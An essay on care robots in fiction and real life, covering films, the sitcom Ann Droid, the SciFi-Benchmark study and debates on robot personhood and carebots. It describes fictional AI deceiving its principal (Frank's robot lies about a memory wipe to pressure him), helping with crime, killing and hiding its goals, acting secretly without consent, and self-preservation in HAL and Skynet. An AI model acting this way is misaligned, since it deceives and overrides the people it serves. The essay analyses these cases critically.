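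In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the detective Del Spooner remembers a crash that trapped him and a twelve-year-old girl in sinking cars. A passing robot estimated his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. It rescued him, although he was shouting at it to save her, and she drowned. A robot that always chose the adult in such accidents would save about four times as many people as one that always chose the child. Counting years of life would not change the choice. If he had 45 years left and she had 70, rescuing him would save about 20 years on average and rescuing her about 8.

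Spooner thinks a human being would have known that the girl's 11% chance of survival was enough. His best argument is that he was willing to give up his own chance, which the robot ignored. The film treats the percentages as exact. If each could be wrong by 20 points, the girl might have had the better chance.

*Robot & Frank* (2012) has the most realistic care decision of these films, apart from the crime. Frank is a retired jewel thief who is losing his memory, and his son gives him a robot to keep him healthy at home. Di Nuovo (2018) notes in an article on robot carers that the robot can cook, clean, socialise and burgle. It helps Frank with a burglary because planning it keeps him alert and active. It also tells him that its owners will wipe its memory if he does not improve, but later admits that it said this only to pressure him, because his health comes before its other instructions.

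A care provider that measured only Frank's sleep, mood and exercise would have rated this robot excellent. The film also raises the practical problem that a robot's memory of its owner's life can become evidence against him. But the main victim is rich and unpleasant, so the audience can enjoy Frank's recovery without thinking much about the people harmed.

In *I Am Mother* (2019), a robot raises a girl from an embryo in a bunker after most of humanity has died. It is patient and affectionate, and teaches her ethics through cases such as a doctor who could save five patients by killing a sixth. She eventually learns that the robot killed an earlier child who did not meet its standards, and that machines under its control caused the extinction to replace people with better ones. Skilful care can serve an aim that the person receiving it would reject. The film has no inspectors, managers or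 relatives who might have discovered the robot's aim sooner.

Raynes-Goldie reports in *The surprisingly human world of robot ethics* that Anna Sawyer, a doctoral researcher in robot ethics at the University of Western Australia, advised the film's makers. Sawyer gives the example of a self-driving car, whose choices in an accident people have to decide in advance, whereas a human driver reacts on the spot. She asks whether the car's choice should change if it could identify the older of two people as a Nobel Peace Prize winner and the younger as someone with a violent criminal record. She also asks whether we would want a robot to sacrifice a priceless work of art to prevent a stubbed toe. A robot in a care home could easily make a similar trade, spoiling a resident's afternoon to save her from a bruise.

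Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), which has no robot revolt, is narrated by a robot that looks after a sick teenager, as Prospect's *Ishiguro's AI tale for our times* (2021) explains. The robot, Klara, runs on sunlight and concludes that the Sun can cure the girl. It gives up some of its own vital fluid to sabotage a machine whose smoke blocks the light, and tells nobody why. The girl recovers, so nothing corrects Klara's belief. Klara's devotion is hard to fault, but it misunderstands the world, and better values would not have fixed that.

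### Ann Droid

The BBC sitcom *Ann Droid*, which began on 17 July 2026, is set in 2029 and is about the kind of robot that governments hope for. After Sue, an elderly widow, has a fall, her son Michael, who is moving out, buys her a discontinued, second-hand care robot. *Diane Morgan's very human robot* (Harris, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that human carers "cost a fortune". Sue does not want the robot and names it Linda, after a sister she hated.

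Diane Morgan, who plays Linda in the BBC comedy *Anne Droid* and wrote it with Sarah Kendall, got the idea partly from a newspaper story about care robots in Japan. In a BBC interview, *Diane Morgan on BBC comedy Anne Droid* (Considine, 2026), she also remembered sending her mother a tablet computer during lockdown, which her mother treated like a bomb. The first episode drew 7.6 million viewers within 28 days, and the BBC has ordered a second series.

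Linda makes decisions with every degree of permission, from giving advice to acting in secret.

| What Linda does | Sue's part in the decision | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Talks her into a heated slipper | She accepts the advice | She trips over it and hits her head |
| Gets her to hospital | She is unconscious | A nurse says she can go home only because of Linda |
| Plants a rose in memory of her husband | She does not know | She decides to keep Linda |
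| Warns her not to remortgage her house for Michael | She hears the warning and decides | She refuses, offers him the money when drunk, and changes her mind when sober |
| Fills her time with dance classes to distract her from her wedding anniversary | She does not know the reason | She works it out after Linda has gone |
| Leaves her a message in her dead husband's voice | She has no say | She goes out to find Linda |

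The advice about the house is the best of these decisions. Linda explains the risk, Sue makes up her own mind, and Linda does not try to stop her when she makes a worse choice after several drinks. A robot that controlled Sue's phone could have blocked the call to Michael, and some families might want it to. Linda is much less careful with other people's privacy. After saving Michael's wife from choking, Linda detects that she is pregnant, which a good nurse would have mentioned to her alone.

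The rose is harder to judge. Sue had struggled to plant it, her son Michael had forgotten to do it for her, and Linda, the robot, planted it at night without a word. Frost (2026), in *Why Diane Morgan’s Ann Droid has a message that is truly poignant*, asks whether it matters that a machine did this when the son forgot. It might have mattered a good deal to a different widow. Linda succeeded if the point was to have a rose in the garden, but if Sue was meant to plant it herself, a better carer would have knelt beside her and held the pot. The message in her husband's voice is riskier still, since some bereaved people would find it unbearable. Both gestures work because the writers decided that Sue would be moved, whereas a real robot would have to act without knowing how the person would respond.

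Much of the comedy in *Ann Droid* (Bennett, 2026) comes from the robot Linda's literal understanding of language. When Sue tells it to piss off, it asks where to. When Michael asks it for an original song to perform, it gives him a well-known hit, and he humiliates himself in public. Real robots of 2026 tend to have the opposite weakness. One that runs on a large language model would probably understand both requests but have great trouble using a spade.

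Reviewers mostly liked the series and mostly wrote about grief. Bennett thought its ideas about artificial intelligence familiar but its characters funny and affecting. The Week's *Ann Droid* collects other reviews. In these, the Guardian's reviewer enjoyed the idea of robot carers who are incompetent but considerate, and the Times' reviewer thought the show wasn't really about robots. The Irish Times' *Ann Droid* (2026) described the show as being about how readily society writes off older people. theartsdesk's *Ann Droid, BBC One review* singled out a scene on a beach where friends have gathered to remember a dead man. Tom can only manage to mention the man's height and favourite band, so Linda recites a poem.

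The main dissent came in *The trouble with Diane Morgan's Ann Droid* by Taylor, who had seen only the first episode. She found it unsettling that a robot might be preferable to a human carer, and thought viewers are tempted to credit Linda, the robot, with sympathy because Morgan is playing it. Morgan made a similar point when asked whether Linda has a heart. She said that of course it doesn't, but that plastic eyes on a computer are enough to make people want to believe it has feelings.

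### Linda and real machines

In The Conversation, two Cardiff University researchers, one in robotics and one in social care, compared Linda with existing machines. A social enterprise in south-west England is testing AI characters that chat with older people living alone who are waiting for a human befriender. West Berkshire Council has tried robotic pets in its care homes. None of these resembles Linda, and the most mature systems only detect a fall and alert a person.

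Linda also takes Sue camping overnight, but most humanoid robots run for between 90 minutes and five hours on a new battery. Linda recognises that Sue is grieving, but a review found that software that infers emotions from faces did worst on older faces. Anger and neutral expressions were among the hardest to identify. Such errors would affect decisions as well as conversation. A robot that mistook a resident's anger for calm might keep pressing her to take her pills, and one that mistook calm for anger might give up too early.

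The researchers were most interested in how Linda encourages Sue to see her friends and plan trips, which needs no strength. They think a companion machine is more useful when it strengthens a person's existing relationships than when it acts as a friend itself, because loneliness comes from feeling that one's relationships fall short, not simply from being alone. Software can already prompt someone to ring a friend, but it would still need judgement to tell whether Sue was staying in because she was lonely or because she wanted an evening to herself.

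They also granted that robots do not get tired or impatient and are available at three in the morning. But in their view, no robot can supply a relationship in which both people choose to be there. This is close to the Sparrows' point about recognition.

### How fictional machines scored

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, turned fiction into a test. Their method was as follows:

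1. A language model listed 824 works in which a robot or other AI makes a decision that matters ethically. They include films, series and novels, along with 95 non-fiction books about AI and robotics.
2. For each work, the model recalled the moments of decision. It described the situation in general terms, recorded what the machine did, and wrote some better and worse alternatives. This gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.
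3. Three people voted on whether 264 of the answers were desirable. These belonged to 51 questions from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same answers, usually by checking them against a robot constitution. The researchers counted how often it agreed with the people.

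In the question from *WALL-E*, a robot that has compacted rubbish for centuries finds a green sprout in an old boot. The people surveyed approved of keeping the sprout and caring for it, but not of crushing it and keeping the boot.

The scores below cover the 189 answers on which all three people agreed. For the second column of figures, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, as in their earlier tests of constitutions.

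| Who or what decided | Agreement with people | With good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | |
| Random choice | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini told to do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
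| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The 95.8% and 92.3% that the study's summary reports for constitutions generated from science fiction come from two different texts, and the first is Asimov's own laws with one round of changes. With an unaltered model, the long list of rules from fiction did no better than Asimov's laws and slightly better than the sentence about humanity. Its advantage was clear only when someone had tampered with the model.

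A score of 95.8% means the model agreed with three people on about 181 of 189 answers. The researchers dropped the answers on which the three disagreed and a few that someone had flagged as faulty, so the score is weak evidence of how the model handles cases in which reasonable people disagree. As in the ASIMOV tests, Gemini without a constitution answered a vaguer question, which may explain part of its lower score.

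The figure for the fictional machines comes from a small sample. If each of the 51 questions contributed at most one decision from the original story, 21.2% must be 7 out of 33. The figure also reflects what makes a good plot, because a machine that scores below random choice has usually been written to go wrong. In *2001*, for example, much of the plot depends on the computer HAL refusing to let an astronaut back into the ship.

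The model, by contrast, had the advantage of learning from text full of plot summaries and arguments about HAL. Sermanet and colleagues accept that this makes it unclear how well the results would carry over to new situations, although they left out the characters' names and many of the alternative answers were new. The model also sometimes recalled plots inaccurately. It described Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, as attacking humanity to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film Skynet is protecting itself.

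In a thought experiment, Bostrom imagined a machine that converts everything, including people, into paperclips. Because Gemini rejected this plan, the researchers argue that a machine with enough general ability to take over the economy would probably also have the common sense to see that nobody wanted it to. That may be so, but Bostrom worried mainly about what such a machine would pursue. A machine could know which answer people prefer and still act on a different goal, as Frank's robot probably did with burglary.

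Rules drawn from fiction can also reflect its violence. One rule the model derived from *R.U.R.* was that a robot should not start violence against people except in immediate self-defence. Another round of amendments removed the exception, but rules written for care homes would probably not have included anything about robot violence. The researchers acknowledge that stories are written to interest a paying audience, which may draw attention away from more mundane problems. Even so, their rules from fiction did well on the more realistic ASIMOV benchmark, so the stories evidently contain a good deal of ordinary caution.

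### Electronic persons and robot witnesses

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Supporters compared this with the legal personality of companies, which can own money and pay damages without anyone thinking they have feelings. The proposal was a practical answer to the responsibility gap, because a robot with an insurance fund could compensate a victim even if no human was at fault.

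In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They argued that people direct a company, whereas no one would direct an electronic person, and that treating a robot like a natural person would imply rights to dignity or pay. They also thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements for distorting its view. Critics of the proposal feared that makers would use the new status to escape liability. The Commission did not take it up, and EU product liability law has instead since moved towards making it easier to claim from the maker.

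Meanwhile, robots were appearing in public institutions. In October 2017 a humanoid called Sophia spoke at a United Nations meeting in New York, and two weeks later Saudi Arabia announced that it was making Sophia a citizen. Sophia's makers defended such appearances as a way to get people thinking about advanced AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun compared Sophia to a conjuring trick. A year later, the social robot Pepper gave prepared answers to a committee of the British House of Commons about the future of work and education. When the robot artist Ai-Da appeared before a House of Lords committee in October 2022, the chair said that it did not have the status of a human witness and that its creator was responsible for its statements.

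In July 2023, nine humanoid robots took part in a press conference at a UN technology summit in Geneva. Grace, a healthcare robot in a nurse's uniform, said it would assist people without taking their jobs. A reporter asked another robot whether it planned to rebel against its creator. It was unclear how much of the robots' answers people had scripted. A more useful question, best put to Grace's manufacturer, would have been how long the robot would keep asking a patient to take medicine she had refused.

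### Turning decisions over to robots

In the late 2010s Panda Labs, a programme of the conservation organisation WWF in Australia, held a public discussion titled "Should We Turn Over Decision-Making To Robots?". One of the speakers, the futurist Ross Dawson, described it in *Robots are already making decisions for us*. Arguing in favour, he said that traffic would flow better and produce less carbon if software could decide when traffic lights change, instead of the lights following a fixed programme.

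Dawson, arguing against, said that people might depend too much on such systems, or trust them to make the right decisions when they did not. He argued that no person or decision is wholly objective, so the people who shape an algorithm should come from many backgrounds. He also feared that machines would take over activities that ought to stay human, though he did not list them. His examples of decisions already made by AI were parole, bail and loans, which are all handled by software without a body. Public debate commonly uses "robot" this loosely, for anything from a spreadsheet to a physical machine like Linda.

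Chesterman offers a clearer way to choose which decisions people should keep. With some machines, such as self-driving cars, people worry mainly about accidents, so it makes sense to let the machine drive if it becomes safer than a person. Other decisions, such as whether to kill in war, may be wrong for a machine to make even if it makes them accurately. A third group, such as a judge's decisions, depend for their legitimacy on who makes them. Care involves all three kinds of decision. Detecting a fall is a matter of accuracy, but forcing medicine on someone who has refused it would trouble people however accurate the robot was, and only someone with the proper authority can decide that that person lacks the capacity to refuse.

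### The argument over care robots

The oldest argument for care robots is need. An article in the Deccan Herald argued that there are nowhere near enough human caregivers for the growing number of older Americans. The usual opponent is the MIT professor Sherry Turkle, who criticises emotional relationships with machines, but the same article reports her observation that a 72-year-old woman found comfort in confiding in Paro, a robot seal. Conor McGinn, who developed the care robot Stevie, made a more modest claim in Should This Exist?'s *Grandma, here’s your robot*. He had seen retirement home residents sitting in front of a television, and thought Stevie was probably better than that, though not as good as a person.

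In 2020 some British care homes planned to introduce wheeled robots that would chat, play music and remind residents about medicine, after an international trial found that they reduced anxiety and loneliness. The Conversation's *Robots to be introduced in UK care homes to allay loneliness* welcomed conversations suited to a resident's interests but warned of a slippery slope, even if the robots were only meant to fill gaps in a stretched system. Both sides could accept McGinn's comparison, but they disagree about whether a home that has bought something better than a television will still try to provide a person.

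Older people in an Australian study described in Pursuit were also divided. Some thought humanoid and animal-like companions patronising because robots only pretend to care, while dogs and people really do. Others liked the idea of a talking companion that would help with tasks and ease loneliness.

By November 2025, the arguments on both sides of the debate over care robots were familiar. In *How concerned should we be about 'carebots'?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green reports that enthusiasts say robots are not meant to replace carers, that talking to one is better than being lonely, and that the machines will become safer and cheaper. Critics reply that robots may be unsafe or expensive, and that human contact will shrink whatever the intention. She adds the concerns of care workers, who seldom appear in stories about robots. They fear losing their jobs and expect heavier workloads, unpaid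 training and having to use their own phones for AI systems.

She thinks the usual media story about the "carebot" is only part of a larger discussion about what good care should be, and that people should worry about who leads that discussion and how they limit it. This seems right. Both sides mostly argue about whether a robot should be in the room at all. They rarely discuss what it should do there when its owner and her doctor want different things.

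### Has drama skewed the debate?

The signatories of the 2018 letter thought that science fiction had distorted politicians' view of robots, and the question in Geneva about rebellion suggests that *R.U.R.* still influences how people think about them. Even in *Ann Droid*, two robots joke about killing their owners. However, nobody has measured how much such stories affect policy, and people also have reasons unrelated to fiction to worry that powerful AI systems could escape control.

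Sermanet and colleagues provide some evidence that the stories are more varied than their reputation. When they had a language model label the reasons for machines' bad decisions in 783 works, the most common were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), a utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and seeking a strategic advantage for only 0.3%. The model labelled the works from memory, so the labels may be unreliable, but they suggest that writers have thought a good deal about the mistakes a care robot might make, although usually in stories about nuclear weapons or spaceships.

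Drama may have skewed the debate by making robots look like people. Audiences can follow a character with a voice and a face, so writers usually choose humanoids over bed sensors, although care homes use sensors far more. A manager's choice of alert threshold for a night monitor could affect every resident, but writers are unlikely to dramatise it. Actors also supply the expressions and timing that make a robot seem to understand. Six episodes of Linda may lead viewers to expect too much of real machines, just as *The Terminator* may lead them to fear the wrong thing.

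A plot also needs a turning point, and most decisions in care do not have one. In a home with 40 residents, robots that gave each resident three reminders a day would give 43,800 a year. If they misjudged 1% of these, by nagging someone who was upset or giving up on someone who had only misheard, they would make 438 mistakes a year, or more than one a day. Most would do little harm, and none would resemble the robot revolts of fiction.
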